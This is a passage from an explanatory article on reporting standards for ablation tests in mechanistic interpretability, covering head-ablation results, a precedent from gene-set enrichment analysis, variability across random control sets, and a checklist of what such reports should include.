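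Real results can differ. Huang's word-copying heads, three of them also in the first layer, beat their layer-matched controls and failed only the specificity test. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the heads Huang selected the same way passed both tests. Unlike the invented test, neither result shows the effect of ablating all five heads at once.

### What to report

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that interpretability has no widely enforced standard for reporting such tests. They call for shared guidelines, including one to run methods on null baselines, but warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

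Gene-set research is a discouraging precedent. *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis* (Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues, 2022) examined 186 published articles. Of 197 analyses that compared a gene list with a background list, which plays the part of the pool, only eight described an appropriate background. This matters because, in seven datasets, switching the background from the genes the experiment detected to the whole genome gave results that were on average only 44% similar. In addition, 43% of analyses did not correct for multiple tests.

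The number of control sets is just as important. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* redirected the attention of sets of 100 heads to either the part of an image containing the right answer or a wrong part, and measured the difference in the probability of the right answer. Across individual layer-matched random sets, this difference ranged from −0.34 to 0.84. Two earlier papers had each used only one random set, so the same discovered heads could have looked excellent or useless depending on which set was drawn.

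A report on an ablation test should therefore include:

- the exact claim, the null hypothesis it has to beat and the measure of performance
- the pool, and whether it contains the candidate's own components
- the properties that the controls match, and how many possible sets match them
- the number of control sets, and whether the researcher fixed it in advance
- the search history, including failed candidates, other circuit sizes and which prompts the search used
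- the replacement rule for the search and for the test, with the results under any second rule
- the effect of every control set, as a plot or a data file, with the candidate marked
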